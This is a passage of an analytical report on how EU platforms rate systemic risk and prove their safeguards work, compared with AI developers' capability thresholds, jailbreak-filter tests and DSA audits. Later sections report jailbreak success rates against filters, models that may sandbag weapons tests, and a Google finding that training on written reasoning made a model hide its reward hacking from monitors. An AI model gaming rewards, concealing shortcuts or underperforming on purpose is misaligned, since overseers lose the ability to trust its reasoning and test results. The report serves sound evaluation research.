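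X's ratings are also hard to compare over time. X (2023) divided the law's four risk categories into 15 assessments. A year later, X used 13 and defined reach and gravity differently. It reported that residual risk had fallen in five areas, including child abuse material, and attributed this to both better safeguards and "a more refined evaluation", but did not separate the two effects.

### Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest

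Meta assigns each risk to a numbered tier. Higher numbers mean more risk, the reverse of X's numbering. Watolla lists the 2024 reports' ratings for three kinds of illegal content.

| Risk | Facebook, inherent to residual | Instagram, inherent to residual |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 to 2 | 4 to 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 to 2 | 4 to 2 |
| Intellectual property | 2 to 2 | 2 to 1 |

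On Facebook, all three risks end at tier 2, although they started far apart. This could be right, because a residual rating combines severity and probability, so a terrible harm that has become very rare may share a tier with a minor harm that is fairly common. But safeguards don't make an abuse image less harmful to the child in it. If the rating for such images fell by three tiers, nearly all of the fall must come from fewer people posting, sharing or seeing them, and Meta would need figures on this to justify the lower rating. By Watolla's account, Facebook's summary of the ratings doesn't give separate scores for severity and probability.

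The ratings for intellectual property raise a smaller puzzle. The risk starts at tier 2 on both services. After safeguards, it stays at tier 2 on Facebook but falls to tier 1 on Instagram, even though the two services share most of their safeguards, according to Bernard. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as Facebook's groups, which Instagram lacks, or a score that fell just across a boundary between tiers, but readers can't tell which from the ratings alone. Bernard found that the two services' ratings differed in only three of 19 problem areas, and child abuse material and intellectual property appear to be two of them.

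Pinterest used words as well as numbers. It rated the probability of illegal content as "possible", the second of four levels, and the severity as "significant", the third. Together these made a medium risk, which its safeguards reduced to low. Watolla reports this as a single rating for illegal content, whereas Meta and X rated several kinds separately. In 2025 TikTok gave an even broader rating, a single residual "Medium" for its effects on fundamental rights as a whole. ECNL points out that TikTok listed the five most relevant rights but did not state how severe or likely the effect on each was. A single rating can hide such differences, since a serious effect on privacy and a slight effect on free expression could produce the same "Medium" as the reverse.

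### What a reader would need to check the drop

To confirm that the risk of child abuse material on Facebook fell from tier 5 to tier 2, a reader would need to know what each tier means, for instance how many people a month come across such material. Meta would also have to explain how it estimated the risk without safeguards, since nobody has seen Facebook without them. Most importantly, Meta would have to measure how much still gets through. Counts of removed posts aren't enough, because they leave out everything the moderators missed. A random sample of what users saw would be better, but it would have to be very large for rare material, and private messages would need a different method.

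Some of this information would help criminals and belongs only in the version for regulators. But a company could publish definitions of its tiers and a rough range for the result without helping them. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) also concluded that platforms have more data than they publish, based on internal documents that emerged in American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. ECNL found that none of the five platforms it reviewed explained what level of risk it would regard as acceptable. Without such a level, readers can't tell whether a company has done enough, even if it has measured the residual risk perfectly.

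### Why arithmetic on ranked labels can mislead

X calculates residual risk by multiplying a score for inherent risk by a score for the strength of its safeguards. The result looks more exact than it is, because the scores only rank the levels and don't measure how far apart they are.

If a company multiplied Pinterest's scores of 2 for probability and 3 for severity, it would get 6. A very unlikely catastrophe, with a probability of 1 and a severity of 4, would score only 4 and get lower priority. But the company could just as well have numbered the four severity levels 1, 2, 4 and 16, which keeps the same order and may describe a catastrophe better because of the larger gap at the top. The first risk would then score 2 × 4 = 8 and the catastrophe 1 × 16 = 16, reversing the priorities even though neither risk has changed.

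The same problem affects any claim about how much the safeguards achieved. Meta's rating for Facebook could fall from 5 to 2 with very different reductions in harm. If each tier stands for twice as much harm as the one below, the safeguards removed 87.5% of the harm, leaving 125 of every 1,000 incidents. If each tier stands for ten times as much, they removed 99.9%, leaving one incident in 1,000. Neither result is the 60% reduction you would get by treating the ratings as amounts of harm.

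Ranked labels can still help a company with limited staff decide which risks to look at first, and X did put terrorist content in Tier 1 despite calling its safeguards robust. X also warns that its scores "should be understood in context and not in isolation". The labels become a problem when a company presents a drop from one label to a lower one as evidence that its safeguards work.

### How AI developers word a threshold

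Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. The next level, "Critical", includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and requires safeguards during development. The platforms' ratings have no such consequence. X's tiers affect the order of its work, but no tier obliges it to withhold or withdraw a feature.

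Some thresholds contain numbers. In the same framework, one sign that a model has reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement is that OpenAI can use it to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. This is more precise than any platform's definition of "high" that reviewers have described, but OpenAI still decides what counts as a generation. The biology threshold depends even more on interpretation, because "meaningful" help could range from a clearer explanation of a published method to step-by-step correction of failed experiments.

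Developers therefore need indirect tests of the danger. Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so testers ask models questions about laboratory problems, or compare how well novices plan a harmless or hypothetical task with and without the model. OpenAI sets indicative scores for its automated tests, and experts study any model that exceeds them more closely, but no single score decides the outcome. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also leave the final decision to people inside the company.

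When test results are ambiguous, a developer may act before it has proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections it requires for models that cross its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. This rule is more cautious than the written one, but it makes the actual boundary harder to locate, because "can't rule out" depends on how much doubt the company's leaders will accept.

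### Two decisions by Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for biology. The lower one concerns help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached it. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it.

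The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is hard to dismiss for this threshold. Testers can check a model's answers about a known pathogen against what experts know, but they have no answers to check against for a weapon that nobody has invented. They must instead infer the ability from related tasks, such as designing harmless molecules or planning difficult research. This works as long as the dangerous ability grows along with the related ones, but earlier results would give little warning if it arrived suddenly.

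The other decision concerned a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, this threshold applies if the company either observes a sufficient acceleration or expects one. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models.

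It is hard to establish that AI has accelerated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code contributed per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality. Better models don't prove that AI sped up the research either. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, attributes much of the unusually large jump in ability that came with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview to larger or improved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. If that is right, the jump came largely from more computing power or better training methods, and progress might slow again.

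Outsiders also see little of the evidence. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, mentions a nonpublic supplement with results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration and questions from a staff survey. METR later judged that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

By acting on expectations, Anthropic avoided waiting for proof that might have come too late. If AI does begin to speed up research sharply, a company that starts building safeguards only after measuring the effect will be behind. But outsiders cannot test an expectation when it is stated. Anthropic could have declared the threshold met six months earlier or later on much the same public evidence, and another developer with the same rule and data could sincerely report that it expected no such acceleration.

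Where the announcement appeared may also have mattered. According to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026), Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November, so the announcement came eight days before the sale. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, which gives a company a reason to disclose a risk early. A developer without such a filing doesn't face that pressure when it makes the same decision.

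This threshold is also distinct from the more dramatic idea of AI that designs and trains its own successor without meaningful human involvement. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* quotes Anthropic's June 2026 view of that stage: "We are not there yet".

### Where thresholds are easier to check

Thresholds have a large advantage over the platforms' inherent ratings because AI developers can test a model without most of its safeguards. Google was right that nobody can observe YouTube without its safeguards, but AI developers often run dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests. This lets them measure something close to inherent risk before release. Outside testers with the same version could repeat the work, and once a model is public, anyone can run at least the published tests on it. A platform's rating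 depends on internal records of what users posted and saw, which outsiders can't recreate.

A claim about whether a model has crossed a threshold can also be shown to be false. If Anthropic writes that a model can't give substantial help with novel weapons, and independent experts later get such help from it, Anthropic was wrong. X's "low" rating for child abuse material is much harder to refute, because X never tied the label to a number and any amount of such material on the platform might be compatible with it.

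A capability test covers only part of what a platform tries to rate. It measures what a model could help someone do, but the risk also depends on how many people will try, what else they need and whether the safeguards stop them. Capability thresholds contain assumptions about these things, for example that the person to worry about is a novice with basic training. A developer also chooses which tests to run, how hard to try to bring out the model's full ability, and how to weigh conflicting results.

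Developers have the most discretion after a model has crossed a threshold, when they must decide whether its safeguards are sufficient for release. X made the same judgement when it graded its safeguards as "managed". OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not give a number for how much risk may remain.

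## Showing that a safeguard works

X lowered its residual risk ratings by grading its own safeguards, and OpenAI releases a high-risk model only if its leaders judge the safeguards sufficient. Both decisions need evidence that the safeguards have an effect. Companies more readily publish a list of measures than this evidence. The list might include a new policy, a larger team, a filter or a partnership with fact-checkers. It shows where a company put its effort, but not whether any of the measures worked.

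Evidence of effect has five parts. The table explains them using an invented example, a platform that adds a filter against scam adverts.

| Part | Meaning | For the scam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | The harm that should fall, as opposed to the work done against it | How often users see scam adverts |
| Denominator | The total that gives a count its meaning | All the adverts users saw |
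| Baseline | The level before the safeguard | The share of scams in the month before launch |
| Comparison | The level there would have been without the safeguard | The share among similar users who don't yet have the filter |
| Sampling method | How the company chose the cases it checked | 5,000 adverts drawn at random from those users saw |

A baseline can't replace a comparison with users who don't have the safeguard. Suppose scams fall from 2% of adverts to 1% in the month after a platform launches a filter. If the police broke up a large gang of scammers in the same month, the share might have fallen to 1.1% without the filter, which would then account for only a tenth of the improvement. The share of scams among adverts shown to users without the filter that month would reveal this.

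Platforms can't always run such an experiment. Nobody should switch off the detection of child abuse images for half the users to measure its effect. A company can still test its detection on known images, or compare countries if it launches a new tool in some of them first. It can also admit that it has a baseline but no comparison.

### TikTok's labels for AI-generated videos

TikTok reported in its 2026 risk assessment that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. This count does not show that the labelling works, and Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether these videos were all the AI-generated content on the platform.

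Without the total number of AI-generated videos posted that year, the published number doesn't show what share TikTok labelled. With a hypothetical total of 80 million, TikTok labelled about 95% of them. With 300 million, it labelled about 25% and left more than 220 million without a label.

The 70% doesn't measure how well TikTok's detection works, because it is a share of the labels. TikTok's systems applied about 53 million labels, and the other 23 million or so were applied some other way, probably mostly by creators. The percentage would rise if TikTok's detection improved, but also if creators stopped labelling their own videos.

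Growth in the number of labels is just as ambiguous. In September 2025, TikTok (2025) reported that the number of videos labelled by their creators had grown 36% to more than 8.7 million, and the number labelled automatically had grown 81% to about 5.5 million. The combined total grew by about half, but if the number of AI-generated videos doubled in that time, the share with a label would have fallen by a quarter.

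TikTok could use a sample to estimate the share of AI-generated videos that carry a label. Suppose it drew 10,000 videos at random from the videos people watched, and reviewers judged 800 of them to be AI-generated. If 600 of the 800 had a label, the share would be 75%, give or take three percentage points. The same sample would show how many ordinary videos were labelled by mistake. Reviewers will miss some convincing fakes, so TikTok could also upload videos it had made with AI tools and count how many its systems detected.

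The labels are meant to prevent people from mistaking an invented scene for a real one, so even full coverage wouldn't prove that they work. To test whether they do, TikTok would have to show the same videos to two groups, with labels for only one, and ask both what they believed.

A percentage can also have the wrong denominator. In its report for the second half of 2025 under the EU's code on disinformation, TikTok says it proactively removed "more than 98%" of the videos that violated its Integrity and Authenticity policies. But a company can only count the violations it knows about. If there were a million violating videos, and TikTok removed 490,000 that it found itself and another 10,000 that users reported, it could truthfully say it had proactively removed 98% of the known violations, even though half of all the violating videos were still online.

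### How platforms draw their samples

Any estimate of what a platform's moderators missed has to come from a sample of posts. User reports are too uneven to serve as that sample, but a simple random sample gives every post the same chance of selection.

The timing of the sample also matters. A sample of new uploads taken before moderation shows what people try to post, while one taken afterwards shows what others can still see. If 2% of uploads break a rule before moderation and 0.5% of the remaining posts break it afterwards, moderation removed about three quarters of the violations. Only the company can draw the earlier sample, because outsiders never see the posts that filters block.

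*Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) looked for such methods in 19 reports from the first round of risk assessments and audits. Its table of risk assessments marks the sampling method as "not clear" for ten of 15 services, including Facebook, Instagram and X. Meta mentioned only "continuous testing".

Some other services sampled for narrower purposes. LinkedIn apparently checked items that its automated systems had flagged, which shows how often those flags are wrong but not how much the systems miss. TikTok concentrated on top-rated videos and major events during elections. This is a sensible way to find dangerous videos quickly, but it can't produce an estimate for the whole platform.

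YouTube came closer to showing that its safeguards work with its Violative Video Rate, an estimate of the violations that its automated systems failed to detect. People review the sampled videos, so the rate measures an outcome. YouTube called the samples "statistically significant" but did not give their size or explain how it treated short and long videos. Statistical significance is a property of results, not samples, so the description doesn't make up for the missing details.

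Sekwenz and colleagues considered Snapchat the best example. It draws random samples every day, estimates how much of its content violates its rules or the law, and gives a margin of error of ±5% at 95% confidence. Most platforms disclosed far less, but Snapchat's margin is ambiguous. If it means five percentage points, an estimate of 1% would have a range of zero to 6%, and Snapchat would need to review only a few hundred posts. If it means 5% of the estimate, the range would be 0.95% to 1.05%, but Snapchat would need to review about 150,000 posts.

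Auditors also draw samples, usually to check whether a company followed a procedure. EY, which audited several of the platforms, typically tested 25 cases when there were more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. When there were fewer cases, it tested a tenth of them, with a minimum of five.

Twenty-five cases are enough to expose a procedure that fails often. But if a procedure fails one time in 20, a random sample of 25 will contain no failures about 28% of the time (0.95<sup>25</sup>). If it fails one time in ten, the chance is still 7%. Such a sample may be adequate for checking whether a platform answers complaints, but it can't measure a rare harm among billions of posts. EY's reports also didn't make clear which features of the cases it had checked, or which risks they concerned.

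The Commission's audit rules let auditors choose their sample size and method, but they must do so "with a view to minimising the detection risk", meaning the risk of overlooking a relevant error, and must justify their choice. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law still doesn't specify well enough how companies should show evidence of risks to fundamental rights in particular.

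Outsiders can measure some outcomes themselves. On a marketplace they can buy products and test them, as happened with Temu. For social networks, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback (2026) collected about 3.3 million posts in October 2025 on five topics, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. It drew 500 posts for each platform and country, and professional fact-checkers judged whether they contained misinformation. Posts with more views were more likely to be selected, so the sample reflects what people saw, not just what was posted. If a tenth of the 500 posts contained misinformation, the margin of error would be just under three percentage points.

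This was the project's second round of measurement, so the first round serves as a baseline. Comparing the two can't show what caused a change, but it could be used to check a platform's claim that it has reduced misinformation. Science Feedback asked the platforms for random samples under the DSA's rules on data access, and only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access through a technical interface, and making the data comparable took extra work.

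### Instagram's numbers in different places

A reader without access to a platform's data can at least check whether its published numbers agree. Besides risk assessments, large platforms publish transparency reports twice a year with moderation totals. They must also send a short record, called a statement of reasons, to a public EU database whenever they remove or restrict something. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compares Instagram's first four transparency reports with the database, the platform's first published risk assessment and the audit.

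They found large differences in the number of accounts Instagram had closed. The table leaves out the first report because the database opened only in late September 2023.

| Transparency report | Closed accounts in the report | Closed accounts in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 | 41% fewer |
| Third | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 | 30% fewer |
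| Fourth | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 | 28% more |

The discrepancy does not prove that Meta invented any of the numbers, because Meta may count the "account terminations" in its transparency reports differently from the "account restrictions" in the database. Closures missing from the database can't be the only explanation, because in the last period the database contained over five million more than the report. A reader who wanted to use closed accounts as evidence of a safeguard's effect wouldn't know which number to use.

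Sekwenz and colleagues also added up the categories of removed content and found that the named ones accounted for only 4.9 million of the 76.3 million removals in the first report. The gap of 71.4 million, which they treat as an inconsistency, looks more like poor labelling, since Meta's total expressly includes "other violations" and the first report had no category for spam. When Meta introduced one in the second report, spam made up 29.6 million of 37 million removals, and the unexplained remainder fell to 1.4 million.

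Total removals then fell to 12.1 million in the third report and 6.8 million in the fourth, about 91% below the first. Spam accounted for nearly all of the fall between the second and third reports. Between the third and fourth, removals for hate speech also halved, from 1.45 million to about 716,000. The reports include no explanation for the fall. People may have posted less hate speech, Instagram may have enforced its rules less strictly, or Meta may have changed how it counts.

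According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Meta's risk assessment listed safeguards such as user education, better fact-checking and the downranking of borderline posts (showing them to fewer people), but gave no figures for their effect. The researchers could not trace the downranking in the moderation figures. They also found no category for election interference in the transparency reports or the database, so readers had no figures to compare with the measures Meta described.

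### Moderation around the 2024 European elections

The European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024 offered a test of safeguards on several platforms at once. In their risk assessments, platforms described special measures for elections, such as closer monitoring, dedicated teams and new automated tools. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for evidence of these measures in the EU database. They analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons that eight social media platforms submitted between 1 March and 31 October 2024. TikTok submitted 646 million of them and LinkedIn fewer than 300,000.

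For each platform, the researchers measured how many decisions it recorded each day and how long it took to act after someone posted the content. They compared three periods: before the vote, between the vote and the election of the Commission President on 18 July, and afterwards. On most platforms the number of decisions grew faster in the middle period, but the changes were small, and the researchers found no meaningful adaptation to the elections.

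They then tested whether the platforms had merely acted late. Several had become slower by early September, which could have meant they were working through posts from June and July. In that case the database would contain a cluster of autumn decisions about election-period posts, but the researchers found none.

The researchers also examined the eight most prominent peaks, and only one was clearly connected to the elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against many comments with election misinformation that people had posted weeks earlier. The researchers could identify the reason because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for harm to elections. On average, the platforms put about 41% of their decisions in a catch-all category for content outside the scope of the service, almost as large a share as when the database opened a year earlier.

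The records have other faults. On one day in May, TikTok submitted about 12,000 statements in which the video was moderated before it was published, though these were only about 0.1% of that day's total. X reported no delay between posts and its moderation decisions, but also said that 99% of those decisions were purely manual. Staff can't review posts the instant they appear, so at least one of X's two claims is probably wrong.

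Tessa and colleagues warn against concluding that the platforms did nothing, since preventive measures may never produce a statement of reasons. A successful warning campaign, for example, would leave fewer posts to remove. Smaller efforts are also hard to see in so much data. TikTok recorded about 2.6 million decisions a day, so 10,000 extra removals of election content in one day would have raised that total by only 0.4%. When the researchers looked more closely at categories, they would have found such an effort only if it fell on one of the unusual days they examined and TikTok had labelled it precisely.

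The study is therefore better evidence about the platforms' reporting than about their moderation. The companies claimed to have made special efforts, but the public record of 1.58 billion decisions neither confirms nor refutes this. A platform could have settled much of the question by publishing how many election-related posts it acted on each week, how many people had seen those posts before it acted, and how many more its reviewers found in a random sample.

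### How AI developers test their safeguards

AI developers can test a safeguard by sending a model the same harmful requests with the safeguard on and off, and counting how many receive a useful answer. Anthropic did this for a set of filters in early 2025, using 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also reported that the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

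That last figure matters because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore measure both how often a model answers harmful requests in safety tests and how often it refuses innocent ones that look harmful. Platforms publish the equivalent of the second rate, but their figures are hard to compare. According to *From Reports to Reality*, Instagram reported that 8.4% of its automated decisions were overturned and TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4%, but the two figures had no common definition.

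Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates coverage tests from robustness tests for the company's safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons. Coverage tests check whether the safeguards respond to the full range of dangerous requests when people ask plainly, and robustness tests check whether they still work when someone deliberately tries to get around them. A filter might recognise every direct question about a toxin and still fail when an attacker splits the question into harmless-looking parts.

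A safeguard's success rate alone doesn't show how well it withstands repeated attacks. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who tries 100 times, with a 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. A useful test report therefore has to state how many people attacked the safeguards, for how long, and with what skills and knowledge of the safeguards.

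In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its filters. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge. This showed what persistent people could achieve, whereas the automated test had measured the average attack. The hours also help readers judge later results, since a report that nobody broke the filter is much stronger evidence after thousands of hours of skilled work than after an afternoon.

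It also matters who tests a safeguard, because its developers may overlook weaknesses they didn't think of when they built it. Google's chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation have separate sections on independent external testing, but its chapter on safeguards does not. Those three chapters are mainly about how dangerous the model's abilities are, and external tests of those abilities don't show whether the model's filters would withstand an attack by outside testers.

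Every test also carries some uncertainty, and developers differ in how openly they state it. In its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) qualified its tests of the abilities that sabotage would require: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, and poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic also considered whether deception by the model could have distorted the results. Google has a section on a similar problem, that a model might recognise a weapons test and deliberately do badly. Platforms have no close equivalent to this problem, though their staff may behave better while an auditor is watching.

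Automated grading adds another source of error. Developers often use one AI model to judge thousands of answers from another because people would take too long. The Google DeepMind researchers warn that many of the cases their graders flagged in users' conversations were probably false alarms. A system card that reports a rate from such a grader should also report how often people agreed with it on a random sample, just as a platform should check its automated moderation.

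### Google's figures on training and written reasoning

Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also contains an unusually informative result about training. Advanced models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in training through a shortcut, such as exploiting a weakness in the grading, instead of doing the task as intended. If the process that scores the model also has access to its reasoning, the model can learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

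Google estimated this effect by analysing an existing small training run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum comments. During training, words connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

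Anyone who had monitored only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. But if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 were silent. By the end there were 1,260, of which about 459 were silent. A count of suspicious words, like a count of removed posts, can fall because there is less harm or because the company sees less of it.

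Google's result has nearly all the parts of good evidence. The share of silent shortcuts is an outcome measure with a clear denominator, and the start of training provides the baseline. For comparison, Google did a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring process. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

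The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any model Google released, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized one. The figures also include only the unmentioned shortcuts that Google recognised, so any it missed would make the true silent share higher. But the result is specific enough for another developer to test by repeating the experiment.

Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally exposed written reasoning to training. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the training signal for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood criticises the company for letting the error go unnoticed for so long. The 8% figure measures how far the error reached in models that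 people used, which Google's small run cannot do, but not how much the models' reasoning changed as a result. To measure that change, a developer would need figures from before and after, like Google's.

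## What the platforms' paid auditors checked and found

The DSA requires an outside auditor to check each platform every year, so the platforms' own word isn't the only evidence that their safeguards work. But each platform chooses and pays its auditor. According to the DSA Observatory, three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in 2024, and only X and AliExpress had a different auditor a year later.

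### From the contract to the company's reply

The audits follow the Commission's detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. The company first gives the auditor information about how it complies, including its benchmarks for the law's vaguer terms. Facebook, for example, takes "without undue delay" in handling users' complaints to mean within 72 hours. The auditor then sets its audit criteria, which it uses to decide whether the company meets each duty, and gathers evidence.

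An auditor can test the company's controls, the internal procedures meant to produce the right result, or check the results directly. For example, to test the duty to confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content, the auditor could examine the procedure for sending confirmations, or report something and see whether a confirmation arrives. Either way, it looks for "reasonable assurance", which FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) of X defines as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". It also sets a materiality threshold, the amount of error it will tolerate before it calls a duty unmet.

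The rules are more demanding for risk assessments. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* points to clauses that require the auditor to analyse whether the company identified its systemic risks diligently and whether its safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective. An auditor with reasonable doubts must also run tests, including on algorithms.

The auditor gives an opinion on each duty, usually on each numbered paragraph of an article, and then an overall opinion. The Commission provides a template for the company's reply, called the audit implementation report. In it, the company must also explain how each measure will bring it into compliance. The auditor does not check these answers, and BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the second audit of X, expressly gives no assurance on them. If a company says it has fixed a problem, no auditor checks that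 claim until the next audit.

### Why nearly every platform failed

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits TikTok, so it has an interest in the subject, but it took its numbers from the published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
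| Positive opinions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, only Stripchat received a fully positive overall opinion. Snapchat received "positive with comments", and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The other 19 services failed, even though auditors gave a positive opinion on about four in five duties.

The cause is a rule in the Delegated Regulation that makes the overall opinion negative if the company fails a single duty. A large service has about 70 duties. If it had a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others, it would have about a 1% chance of meeting them all (0.94<sup>70</sup>). Real failures tend to cluster in the same services, so a few more services meet every duty than this calculation suggests.

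Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) objects to this rule. EY judged that Google's five designated services met 331 of 352 duties, or 94%, yet gave all five a negative overall opinion. Google argues that such a binary standard doesn't accurately reflect compliance, because a negative opinion may concern paperwork, an isolated event or a fault the company has already corrected.

Some of the failures were narrow. When a platform rejects a report of illegal content, it must tell the person how to challenge the decision. EY found that Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping had left this out in two of 30 samples. That is 6.7%, above EY's 5% materiality threshold for Google, so all three services failed the duty. One omission, at 3.3%, would have been below the threshold. With so few samples, chance strongly affects the result. A service that left the information out 3% of the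 time would have a 23% chance of failing on a random sample of 30, and one that left it out 10% of the time would have an 18% chance of passing.

Other failures were harder to attribute to bad luck. YouTube had not published 24 of its 33 sets of terms in all the EU's official languages, though 23 of those 24 were missing only two languages. It also failed to deal promptly with three of ten sampled notices from trusted flaggers, organisations with official status for reporting illegal content. The overall opinion treats all these faults alike, so the opinions on individual duties are much more informative.

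Negative opinions on individual duties nearly halved between the two years, which KPMG calls a steady improvement. Companies corrected some faults. For example, nine of Google's 21 negative findings in 2025 related to the first audit and concerned problems that Google fixed during the second. But the comparison includes four newly audited services and a new auditor for X, and the percentages leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion.

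Nobody can yet calculate comparable totals for 2026, because some companies had not published by 1 December. The auditors also had more to check. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, lists additions including the EU's code on disinformation, new rules on researchers' access to data and new guidelines on protecting minors.

### How the risk assessments passed

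The duty platforms failed most often in 2025 was to tell people promptly what happened to their reports and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on it. They rarely gave negative opinions on the risk duties, according to KPMG's figures for 2025.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
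| Consider the influence of recommender systems, moderation, advertising and other factors (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | none |
| Adopt suitable safeguards (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

How good these results are depends on whether "positive with comments" counts as a pass. Google counts it as one, and by that standard about three quarters of services passed the duties to assess risks and adopt safeguards. But auditors were much less satisfied with this work than with how companies met their other duties. Where they reached a conclusion, they gave a fully positive opinion on safeguards in 37% of cases, compared with 79% across all duties. They mostly expressed their doubts as comments, which don't affect whether a company passes.

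The auditors' comments were mostly about procedure. The DSA Observatory found that in the first round, auditors checked whether a company had a documented process, had linked each risk to a safeguard and had paperwork that matched the law's requirements. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs an extra risk assessment, but none told its client that it should have assessed a particular feature. That would have required the auditor to decide how large an effect on risk is "critical", which the law does not define.

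Holznagel considers this one of the main failings of the first audits. EY wrote in its report on YouTube that it had inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasons behind each probability and severity score. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned any of them or formed its own view of the risks in YouTube's design, and the wording suggested to him that it had not. He admits that the Commission's rules contribute to the problem, because their detail on this subject is mostly about how the company carried out its assessment. But the law requires auditors to assess compliance, and a company can follow its own procedure in full and still miss its most serious risk.

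### One recommendation to Google

An auditor's recommendation may change little. In 2025, for example, EY found that all five of Google's services met the duty to assess their risks "in all material respects", but it still recommended that Google document its risk scores well enough for an auditor to repeat them.

EY suggested that Google do this between 30 September 2024 and 28 August 2025, a period that ended the day after EY completed its report. Judging by the starting date, the recommendation seems to have originated in the first audit. Google replied that it had already refined its explanations, so that the information needed to repeat a score was now "fully contained within the assessment model".

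The next field in the Commission's template is for the company to explain why the measure is effective, where this is not immediately observable. Google wrote "N/A". Outsiders cannot observe an internal scoring model, so an explanation would have been useful. At its next audit, EY can check whether it can now reproduce the scores. If it can, this will show that Google applies its method consistently, but not that the scores are correct, because two people using the same bad scale can reach the same wrong answer.

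EY also recommended that Google make clear that three risks about the quality of apps, including apps for children, were risks of the apps available on a service and not of the service itself. Google went back to its 2023 wording.

### Criteria copied from the law

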